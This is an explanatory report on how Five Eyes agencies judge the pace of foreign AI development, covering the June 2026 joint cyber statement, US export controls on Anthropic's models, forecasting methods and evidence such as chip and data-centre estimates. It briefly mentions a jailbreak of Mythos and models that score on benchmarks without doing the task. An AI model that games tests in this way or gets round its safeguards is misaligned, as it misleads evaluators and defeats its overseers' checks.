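# How Five Eyes intelligence agencies judge the pace of foreign AI development

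## The agencies, their documents and the AI terms involved

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Governments in all five countries want to know how fast other states, above all China, are advancing in artificial intelligence (AI), because the answer affects export controls, military planning and the defence of computer networks. An agency that answers this question makes a timeline judgement, which is a statement about when a capability will exist or how soon a rival will have it. Most of these judgements are secret, but outsiders can study a small number of published texts, as well as the agencies and procedures that produce the judgements, which the governments describe fairly openly.

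### What the partnership shares

The partnership grew out of wartime codebreaking. During the Second World War, the US Army and the US Navy each built up ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of foreign communications. On 5 March 1946, Britain and the United States signed an agreement, first called BRUSA and now UKUSA, to continue the cooperation in peacetime. Over the next ten years they drafted appendices that also dealt with the other three countries, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) page that contains the declassified papers. Canada joined in 1948, according to Statewatch's *UK-USA*, and Australia and New Zealand followed in 1956.

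The NSA press release *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) describes the 1946 UKUSA agreement as still the foundation of signals intelligence cooperation. The agreement lists what the parties exchange: intercepted traffic, communications documents and equipment, the results of traffic analysis and codebreaking, decrypted and translated messages, and information about how foreign communications organisations work. The list covers material that analysts use to make judgements, but not the judgements themselves. An American and a British analyst can read the same intercept about a Chinese laboratory and come to different conclusions, each in a paper for their own government.

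The five countries now cooperate on much more than intercepts. Their security ministers met in Sydney in August 2026 and agreed on "joint assessment on emerging threats", though the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) uses that phrase in a passage on terrorism. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) deals more directly with AI. Under that October agreement, the two governments will regularly exchange information on what the most advanced models can do and how to test them, and will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting.

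### Four kinds of body

Collectors obtain information that its owners would rather keep. The NSA and Britain's GCHQ do so by intercepting signals; the CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service recruit human sources. All-source assessment offices combine what the collectors send them with everything else the government can find out, and write the conclusions. Cyber security agencies protect networks and tell organisations how to protect their own. AI testing bodies run experiments on models. Each of the five countries has the first three:

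| Country | Signals intelligence collector | All-source assessment office | Cyber security agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency | National Intelligence Council | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; NSA's own cyber security arm |
| United Kingdom | GCHQ | Joint Intelligence Organisation | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment | Intelligence Assessment Secretariat | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment |
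| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Office of National Intelligence | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau | National Assessments Bureau | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the Government Communications Security Bureau |

Britain's assessment office, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, describes analysis as finding the pieces of a jigsaw and fitting them together, and assessment as giving an understanding of the whole picture even when pieces are missing. Its work is "all-source", meaning that it uses material at every level of classification. Some of this is secret intelligence, but often it comes from the media or think tanks, and the office also consults diplomats, academics, companies and foreign partners. Its work explicitly includes emerging technology. Open material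 is probably more useful for assessing AI than a missile programme, because AI developers publish papers and release products that anyone can try.

The American counterpart, the National Intelligence Council (NIC), dates from 1979 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. According to ODNI's *Who We Are*, the NIC's senior members, the National Intelligence Officers, each cover a region or a subject and coordinate the views of all the agencies on it. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays *New York Times* reporting that Jay Clayton, who in August became ODNI's third head of 2026, has fired several officials, moved others and cancelled projects of both predecessors to return the office to its traditional coordinating role.

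Cyber security agencies write for companies and public bodies, so they publish far more than the assessment offices do, and much of what the public hears from the Five Eyes about AI comes from them. In four of the five countries, the agency is part of the signals intelligence service, which puts it close to secret material. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also does its own assessments. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

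The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government testing bodies, not intelligence agencies. They give models tasks and record the results. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, and Australia announced one in November 2025. CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST and was renamed in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit under the new name, in which "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The remit includes evaluating American and adversary systems, judging the state of international competition, and working with the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. CAISI already works with the NSA and other parts of government in a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, which had participants from more than ten agencies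 by May 2026, according to NIST.

It is unclear how much of CAISI's measurement will remain public. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The halt in publication mainly affects outside readers, since CAISI can presumably still pass results to the intelligence agencies through the taskforce.

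### From a question to a public sentence

A US official might ask when China will have a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The most formal kind of answer is a National Intelligence Estimate, and the official procedure for producing one is public. Based on the general rules, a question about AI would presumably follow that procedure.

After the decision to write an estimate, the NIC circulates terms of reference, which define the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it together, and the heads of the agencies then consider it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. If the draft reveals a gap in the evidence, the National Intelligence Officer in charge can task agencies for more analysis and work with ODNI officials on new requirements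 for the collectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*. Britain similarly links assessment to collection. According to a UK government booklet from around the turn of the century, GCHQ chooses what to intercept based on requirements that the Joint Intelligence Committee draws up and ministers approve.

The Joint Intelligence Committee also gives British papers their authority. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the draft, and senior representatives from across government meet in the committee to review and endorse it. The committee's remit includes scientific and technical matters and early warning.

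Agreement among many agencies takes time. For one American estimate described by OODA Loop, the NIC began with roundtables of experts in October 2006 to settle the terms of reference. A draft went to the agencies in May. Over several days of meetings, officers from the collecting agencies checked whether the text used their sources properly, and the NIC encouraged analysts to register dissents. Two outside experts read the final product, and the heads of the agencies approved it on 21 June. The process took eight months, which is acceptable for a subject that changes slowly. A paper on AI that took as long could describe models that had been superseded by the time it reached readers, so agencies probably rely on shorter, quicker papers for this subject.

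National Intelligence Estimates cover foreign developments and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, do not directly compare US and foreign capabilities. Judging how far behind China is requires such a comparison, but an estimate can describe Chinese models in detail without assessing American ones. This is one reason why CAISI's instruction to evaluate both sides matters so much to the question of pace.

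Most finished assessments stay classified, but some are released in part. The NIC, for example, released the key judgements of an estimate on "gray zone" conflict (hostile acts short of war) through ODNI's *National Intelligence Council*. US law also requires the agencies to report on worldwide threats each year. The NIC prepared the current report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), with all the agencies, using information available on 14 March. About one page of it covers AI. According to the foreword, policymakers can get more in a classified setting, so the public version contains the conclusions and little of the reasoning.

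### Raw reporting, assessment and advisory

This process produces three kinds of document, which deserve different degrees of trust. Raw reporting is what a collector obtained from one source, such as an intercepted message, a satellite photograph or an agent's account of a meeting. In an assessment, analysts weigh several kinds of source and state a conclusion and its uncertainty, which the British agencies express in fixed terms of probability. An advisory is a public document that tells organisations what to do, and it need not include the analysis behind it.

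Suppose a collector intercepts a message in which a manager at a Chinese company promises a superior that a new model will match the best American one by March. The raw report is accurate if the manager wrote that, even if the promise is not credible. In an assessment, analysts would weigh the promise against the company's supply of chips, its record of meeting deadlines and the test scores of its last model, and might conclude that March is unlikely. An advisory based on that assessment might just tell hospitals and banks to install security updates faster. Someone who had only the advisory could not infer what the manager wrote, or even tell that the warning had anything to do with China.

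GCHQ also sends raw reports to government departments and military commands, so a minister may read the manager's boast well before any analyst has assessed it.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The NCSC's glossary defines frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced systems", so the standard rises as AI improves. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now. A forecast that a country will have "frontier AI" by some year is therefore hard to check unless the forecaster also names a specific ability the AI must have.

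Every such model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 and CAISI then assessed. Open weights let foreign analysts examine a model directly instead of relying on reports about it, but they also make its capabilities more widely available. The NCSC judged that capable open models likely make it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence.

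A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred programming problems that a model either solves or fails. Because every model is given the same tasks, scores can be compared across countries and dates. Scores can mislead when a model's training data included the answers or when the model earns points without doing the task, a problem CAISI has written about and calls cheating.

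Computing power is the amount of calculation a developer has available to train and run models. It depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, so an outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company has can estimate an upper limit on the models it could train in a year. What the company achieves within that limit depends on its data and its engineers' skill, which are much harder to observe.

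Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This complicates judgements of pace, because it lets a follower stay close behind a leader without having solved the same problems itself. A small gap would then be weak evidence of how well the follower would do without access to the leader's models.

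### Three meanings of "pace"

When an official asks about the pace of foreign AI, the question can refer to three different quantities.

The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a rival's model reaching the same level. If an American model first achieved a benchmark score in January and a Chinese model achieved it in September, the lag at that score is eight months. Nobody can measure the lag at levels the rival has not yet reached, so the measured figure always describes the past, and a claim about how long a rival will take to match today's best American model is a forecast. The lag can also differ between benchmarks.

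Agencies also forecast when a capability will arrive, which does not require comparing countries. The forecaster has to define arrival, since a model may exist in a laboratory for months before its release, and criminals may need longer still to put it to use. In 2025, for example, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced cyber attacks unlikely by 2027. A rival's target date is different from an agency's forecast. In March 2026 the then Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, in remarks printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In that sentence she described China's aim and gave no date by which the agencies expect China to succeed.

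The remaining quantity is how quickly an assumption goes out of date, which depends on the speed of the whole field and hardly at all on who leads it. Suppose a rival stays exactly eight months behind the leader, and some measurable ability of the leading models doubles every eight months. The leader is then always twice as good as the rival. If the doubling time falls to four months, the leader is four times as good, because two doublings fit into the same eight-month lag. In general, with a lag *L* and a doubling time *d*, the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's is 2 to the power of *L*/*d*. A report that the lag is steady can therefore be correct while assumptions about what the rival's models can do go out of date twice as fast as before.

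Public texts do not always distinguish these quantities. NSA's June advisory, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), uses "months" both for the time until the arrival of models that will transform cyber attack and defence and for the time in which assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took it to mean the time until such models reach the public, although the statement gives no release date. For a company deciding how fast to install security updates, the time in which assumptions become outdated may be the most useful of the three. The NCSC found in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, so a company that allows itself a month for updates is relying on an outdated assumption about how quickly attackers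 act.

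## What the public statements claim about the pace of AI

To judge how fast a rival is advancing, an agency must first specify which country or group it is judging, which ability, how good the ability must be, and by when. The best-known public warning about AI from the Five Eyes, the joint statement that the NSA and its partners issued on 22 June 2026, specifies almost none of this, and readers took from it quite different ideas of what was supposed to happen within months.

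### Two sentences about months

The three-page statement addresses boards and executives. Near the top, the signatories write that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform attack and defence. They then write, in the sentence that made the headlines, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

It is unclear what is supposed to happen within months. Models might exceed expectations by then, or the transformation of attack and defence might have begun or be complete. The signatories cite no industry forecast, so readers cannot look up the expectations that the models are going to exceed. They also do not make clear whose view this is. The sentence is a judgement if the view is the agencies' own, but it is closer to raw reporting if they are passing on what AI developers, who have a product to sell, told them about coming models.

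On the last page, the signatories make the more cautious claim that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years." The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. The claim was therefore arguably already true when the agencies published it, and does not depend on a forecast of AI progress.

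Neither sentence gives a probability or confidence level, and the text names no country, company, model or source of evidence. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that the agencies did not specifically cite secret or classified sources. British officials have been more exact on the same subject. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covers a stated two-year period, and its 2025 successor, as quoted in ADS's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk* (2025), uses the phrase "almost certainly".

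The six signatories, two from the United States and one from each of the other countries, all head cyber security agencies or directorates. Nobody from an all-source assessment office signed. The document is an advisory that contains one sentence resembling an assessment. Outsiders cannot find out whether that sentence is based on a long classified paper or whether the six simply agreed on it as a fair summary of what specialists were telling them.

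The agencies' own announcements tend to make the weaker claim, so it is the safer one to quote on pace. The Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber centre signed the statement alongside the NSA, left the timeline sentence out of its summary. It said that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so assumptions about risk can go out of date in months. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also leaves the sentence out of *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), and tells organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents, without giving a date. Rajiv Gupta, who heads the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), spoke of a pace "that demands action now".

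### How the press read it

Most journalists chose the stronger sentence and added details it left out. In the CNN story *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan reported that models capable of major attacks on governments and businesses were months away. Davies (2026) gave much the same account in *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, but noted that the agencies had named no company or model. This reading is hard to reconcile with another line in the statement, where the signatories write that adversaries are already using AI to move faster. Attacks with AI were under way in June 2026. The agencies may have meant more severe attacks, but they did not specify how severe.

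CyberScoop took "months" to mean the time until the public can get hold of such models. It reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. Stanciuc read it the same way, but nothing in the agencies' statement supports this reading. CyberScoop also argues that wide availability is likely because open models have usually run six to eight months behind the leading companies. That is a reasonable basis for CyberScoop's own forecast, but it doesn't show that the agencies made the same one.

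Others read the statement as a warning that foreign rivals were catching up. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects it with concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may rapidly catch up with American AI. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, went further. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that the warning underscored what the committee had heard from industry leaders, that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from frontier capabilities comparable to America's. The statement had used "months" for the time until an unspecified change in cyber security, while Garbarino used it for China's lag behind the United States. The evidence for that lag came from the committee's roundtables, briefings and hearings, and the statement added none.

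The Straits Times stayed closest to the text, reporting that models were improving quickly enough to outsmart prevailing security know-how within months.

One of these readings can be true when another is false. Mythos's ability to find flaws had already alarmed governments while Anthropic was still rolling it out in stages, so the dangerous capability existed before the public had it, and no foreign developer had to match it first. A Chinese military laboratory could equal Mythos in secret, and foreign developers would then have caught up without the public gaining access. An American company could publish the weights of an equally capable model, and criminals everywhere would then have it even if no foreign developer had progressed. Governments would respond to the first case with faster security updates, to the second with tighter controls on the chips that rivals need, and to the third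 with rules on releasing weights.

### The export control of June 2026

The statement appeared ten days into a dispute over foreign access to American AI models, which made it easy to read the statement as being about foreign AI. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, the public-facing Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented.

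The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but CyberScoop also reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what Amazon described in the threat report that had persuaded the administration to act. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from China.

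The legal grounds are more informative about how officials were thinking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of the two provisions the Commerce Department invoked concerns an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries that include China and Russia. That is a judgement about who might use an American model, so it implies nothing about how soon Chinese engineers could build one. A state can acquire a capability through access, theft, distillation or its own development, and an agency that forecasts when China will "have" a capability needs to settle which of these count.

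On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the change to security commitments by Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

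The episode directly affected at least one signatory, the Canadian centre, which had gained access to Mythos earlier in June, before Anthropic suspended the model, according to BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*. New Zealand's agency was also using frontier models at the time. Some of the people behind the statement could therefore draw on their colleagues' experience of such systems, as well as on what developers told them.

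Around the same time, the American cyber defence agency CISA cited AI when it cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days (Satter, *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, Reuters). Departments have to do more work to meet such a deadline, so it is better evidence of what officials believed than any phrase in the statement. But it concerns the speed of attackers in general, and no one can infer from it whether China's AI is advancing at all.

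### The surprise that officials described to Axios

The link to foreign development comes from press reporting, not from the statement itself. In the same week, unnamed officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. According to the article, China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had expected, and with much cheaper models.

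If the report is accurate, it is the most direct public sign that the agencies had estimated a timeline for foreign AI and that developments came sooner than they expected. But the evidence is thin, because the report does not specify which agencies were surprised, what they had expected, or by what measure the two countries had come closer. Without these details, readers cannot judge the size of the error. An agency that found a nine-month lag, for example, could have expected twelve months or three years.

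The article's examples also mix several kinds of progress. On a leaderboard by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. That is evidence of what a Chinese developer can produce, though perhaps with help. In February, Anthropic had accused three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models through thousands of accounts. The Japanese example, Fugu Ultra from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is an orchestrator, a system that passes each task to one of several publicly available models. Sakana said it could reach the level of Mythos by using the work of American laboratories as interchangeable parts. This may have brought Japan's users closer to the frontier, but it is separate from Japan's ability to train a frontier model from scratch. An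 agency that had forecast only that ability might not have been wrong.

GLM-5.2 came out six days before the statement. Six agencies in five countries probably needed longer than that to agree on a text, so whatever surprised them likely began before the model's release.

### Familiar advice and the case for a blunt warning

Satter called the statement "light on details" and noted that it mostly restated core advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. CyberScoop judged the guidance largely the same as it had been for decades. When Information Age, an Australian publication, asked how companies should approach AI adoption, a spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate pointed to existing advice. The signatories acknowledge that the actions they recommend "are not new, but are now urgent".

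Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs (2026) that the warning was "fear-mongering". Swift thinks the threat is already here, not months away, because an AI agent with the usual tools and instructions can run a conventional attack campaign. In Swift's view, AI has no special technique that human attackers lack. But Swift said it would be a win if the mention of AI persuaded organisations to fix weaknesses they have neglected for years.

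One of the best arguments for the statement as written is that a board does not need to know whether the chance of some event is 60 or 80 per cent, or whether the attacker will be Chinese, to decide that its systems should receive updates within days. Those updates are worth making even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Richard Horne, who signed for Britain, has argued elsewhere that leaders and boards must champion these measures because cyber risk is business risk, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. They are more likely to read three blunt pages than an assessment full of qualifications. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". Few of those businesses employ anyone to interpret an intelligence judgement.

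John Strand, a security consultant who spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, thought the danger was greater than many people understand. He told ClearanceJobs that assumptions about warning time and attacker effort were rapidly becoming outdated. This view supports the statement's weaker claim and does not depend on any foreign laboratory.

The blunt sentence is good enough for a decision about software updates, but it is not enough to support the claim about China that Garbarino used it for. An official deciding on export controls would need to know what China can do, how that compares with the United States and how the difference is changing, none of which the statement covers.

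### An aim for 2030

The US Annual Threat Assessments at least name a country and a year. In the 2025 edition, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted national-level strategy" to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies applied "almost certainly" to the existence of the strategy, not to its success, so the judgement will still have been correct if China falls far short in 2030.

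A year later, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) used the same logic with slightly different wording. She gave the House intelligence committee the same 2030 aim as the Senate and called China the most capable competitor in AI. She no longer expressed a probability, and she replaced "most influential AI power" with "global AI leader". Neither term was defined. Different countries might lead in the quality of their best model, the number of people who use their models, and military applications.

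Judgements of intent do not show how fast a state is progressing, though they are useful because a state that wants to lead will spend money and take risks to do so. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) finds that AI is far more prominent in the 2026 report than in the reports of the previous two years. In the passages it quotes, the agencies credit China with a sizable talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. These are reasons to expect progress, but the quoted passages include no estimate of how much or how soon.

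The 2025 edition comes closer to judging pace when it discusses chips. The agencies wrote that China had made advanced 7-nanometre chips but would struggle to produce them in high quality and volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits. Analysts can track this bottleneck, but the edition gives no date for when China might overcome it.

The agencies publish numerical forecasts on other subjects. In the same House testimony, Gabbard said they estimate that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On Iran, she distinguished capability from intent, saying it could use existing technology to begin developing a militarily viable intercontinental missile before 2035 if it tried. The public testimony contains no such numerical forecast or capability estimate for Chinese AI,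 though the classified version may. Part of the reason is probably that analysts can count missiles, but to forecast AI leadership they would first have to decide what to count.

### Turning "months, not years" into a claim that could fail

Suppose an analyst had to rewrite the June statement as a forecast about China. With invented numbers, it might read:

There is a 70 per cent chance that, by 22 June 2027, a Chinese developer will have released an open-weight model that is at least as good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help as Mythos 5 was on 22 June 2026. The measure is how many of 100 test programs each model can exploit in this way.

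| Element | Joint statement | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | None named | A developer based in China |
| Capability | Transforming attack and defence | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help |
| Threshold | Above "current industry expectations" | Mythos 5's result on the same 100 programs |
| Date | "Months" | 22 June 2027 |
| Probability | None | 70 per cent |

Each entry closes a loophole. The actor must have released a model with its own weights, so an orchestrator that calls American models would not count. The threshold is Mythos 5 as it stood on a fixed day, not a moving frontier. If Mythos 5 succeeded on 40 of the programs, a Chinese model that succeeds on 41 would pass, and one that succeeds on 35 would not. The testers, perhaps CAISI, would have to keep the programs secret and give both models the same time and computing power. Because "months" could mean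 three or twenty, the twelve-month deadline is a choice the analyst has to defend.

A 70 per cent forecast should fail three times in ten, so one failure does not refute it. Forecasters therefore score many forecasts together, commonly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 each time, so an agency with a worse average than that is adding nothing. The June statement cannot be scored because by December 2026, more than five months later, there was still no agreed event for judging it right or wrong.

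The word "released" makes the rewritten claim easy to check, since anyone could download the model and test it. It may also make the claim less useful to a defence ministry, which has to worry about unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". Changing "released" to "trained" would cover such models, but the agency would then need evidence from inside the Chinese programme to check the claim.

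## Gathering evidence about a foreign AI programme

Anyone can follow what a foreign developer releases. Agencies have to combine other evidence, from customs records to intercepted messages, to work out what it has not released and what it will be able to build next year. How agencies combine this evidence is secret, but think tanks, journalists and companies have worked with most of the open sources, so the strengths and faults of those sources are fairly well known.

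### Why AI is harder to watch than missiles

Missile programmes are hard to hide. Satellites photograph the silos and factories, sensors pick up the heat and radio signals from test flights, and a state that wants a reliable weapon has to keep testing it. Even so, American analysts misjudged the Soviet arsenal in the late 1950s.

AI development also leaves physical evidence, because training takes buildings full of chips that use a great deal of electricity. But much of the progress comes from better algorithms and data, which satellite imagery and customs inspections can't detect. If an engineer in Hangzhou works out how to train the same model with half the computation, the lab will still have the same building, chips and power bill the next day.

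Most of the developers are private firms. According to MeriTalk, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference in September 2026 that the agency needs different targets because much of the relevant information is in the private sector, outside government and military systems. A source in a defence ministry can report what the ministry has ordered, but may not know about a company's best model if the company trained it before any official asked for it.

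Unreleased models are probably the worst of these problems. A developer may hold back a finished model for safety tests, for commercial reasons or because the government wants it first. If it finishes a model in February and releases it in June, an analyst who relies on release dates is four months behind. If it never releases the model, the analyst may never find out about it. Published models therefore show only the minimum a country can do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, warns that the arrival of AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks might be "neither discrete nor observable". It recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to such AI and the performance of frontier systems.

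### Papers and downloadable models

Chinese developers publish a great deal, and their papers are the best open evidence of how they work. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives the number and type of chips, the amount of training data and the model's design. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, and most measurements of the capability lag begin with tests of models released in this way.

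Developers publish this evidence only when they choose, normally after training has finished. It can also mislead without containing anything false. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and said in its report that this left out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took the figure as the price of catching up with American laboratories. Developers also have no obligation to describe failed attempts or where their data came from.

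Published evidence is useful only if someone who can understand it reads it in time. DeepSeek's competitive and apparently cheap model surprised OpenAI in early 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). When DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors that January, the paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, had been public for about a month.

### Chips

Legally imported chips are much easier to count than smuggled ones, because customs data and chip companies' accounts appear within months. Court cases reveal smuggling routes and methods, but often long after the chips have arrived, and they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

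Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that analysts using its low and high ends could reach very different judgements of China's AI capacity. The chip industry has been slow to accept that smuggling is a problem. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and said that the company had complied with export controls.

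Domestic production is only one part of a country's chip supply. In an unusually precise public estimate, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. But Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS had reported in March, citing government officials, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so that stock was enough for about a million chips, several times Kessler's figure for a year's production. Counting only domestic production would therefore underestimate China's supply. Analysts would also overestimate how many chips Chinese factories can make if they assumed that every new Ascend chip was produced domestically.

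Chinese developers can use chips that are outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on Nvidia chips in rented servers. A count of chip imports into China would not include those chips.

### Data centres

Large data centres take a year or more to build, so satellite images can give early warning of computing capacity. Analysts look at the cooling equipment on the roof and the size of the electrical substation to estimate how much power the site can use, and from that how many chips it can run. An Nvidia chip of the H100 generation needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them.

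Images of a data centre show the building but not which chips are inside, whether anyone has installed them or who is using them. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Power records help identify empty halls, which consume little electricity, but they are less useful for telling whether a hall is training a new model or serving chatbot customers, because both can use similar amounts.

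Small sites can lead analysts to underestimate a programme. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have needed about three megawatts, an ordinary load for a commercial data centre. An analyst searching satellite images for China's largest construction projects would have had no reason to notice the site.

### Hiring, funding and procurement

Job advertisements show which skills a company lacks, and they can appear well before a product does. Funding records show how long it can keep spending. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the leading Chinese developers, both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish accounts. These sources are better evidence of effort than of results, and companies have reasons to advertise impressive-sounding posts they may not fill.

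Procurement notices are more useful for judging military demand. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The contracts showed what units were trying to buy, such as intelligent vehicles and image analysis tools. The most sensitive purchases presumably never appeared in public notices, and a signed contract does not prove that the equipment works.

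Using these sources can also lead a government to restrict access to them. In 2023 China cut back foreign access to several corporate and academic databases, and the Wall Street Journal linked the decision to American think tank reports based on Chinese public records. An analyst who sees fewer AI contracts after such a change needs to work out whether the military is buying less or publishing fewer of its contracts.

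### Human sources and intercepted communications

Only secret sources are likely to reveal an unreleased model directly. An engineer could describe its internal test results, and an intercepted message could show when its developers plan to finish it.

Recruiting such an engineer is slow and dangerous. Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) reports that Ellis said Cold War techniques were becoming much harder to use, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology. The CIA has turned to public appeals. CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* describes a Mandarin film in which a fictional mid-level officer, disgusted by corrupt leaders, decides to contact the agency. A real mid-level officer might know what the military wants from AI, but a private company's researchers would know more about the quality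 of its next model, and the film is not aimed at them.

An agency with a source in place can receive reports about a model before its release. Even an honest source may be wrong, since someone in one team may have heard only rumours about another team's model. A source may also exaggerate to stay valuable, or be working for Chinese counterintelligence.

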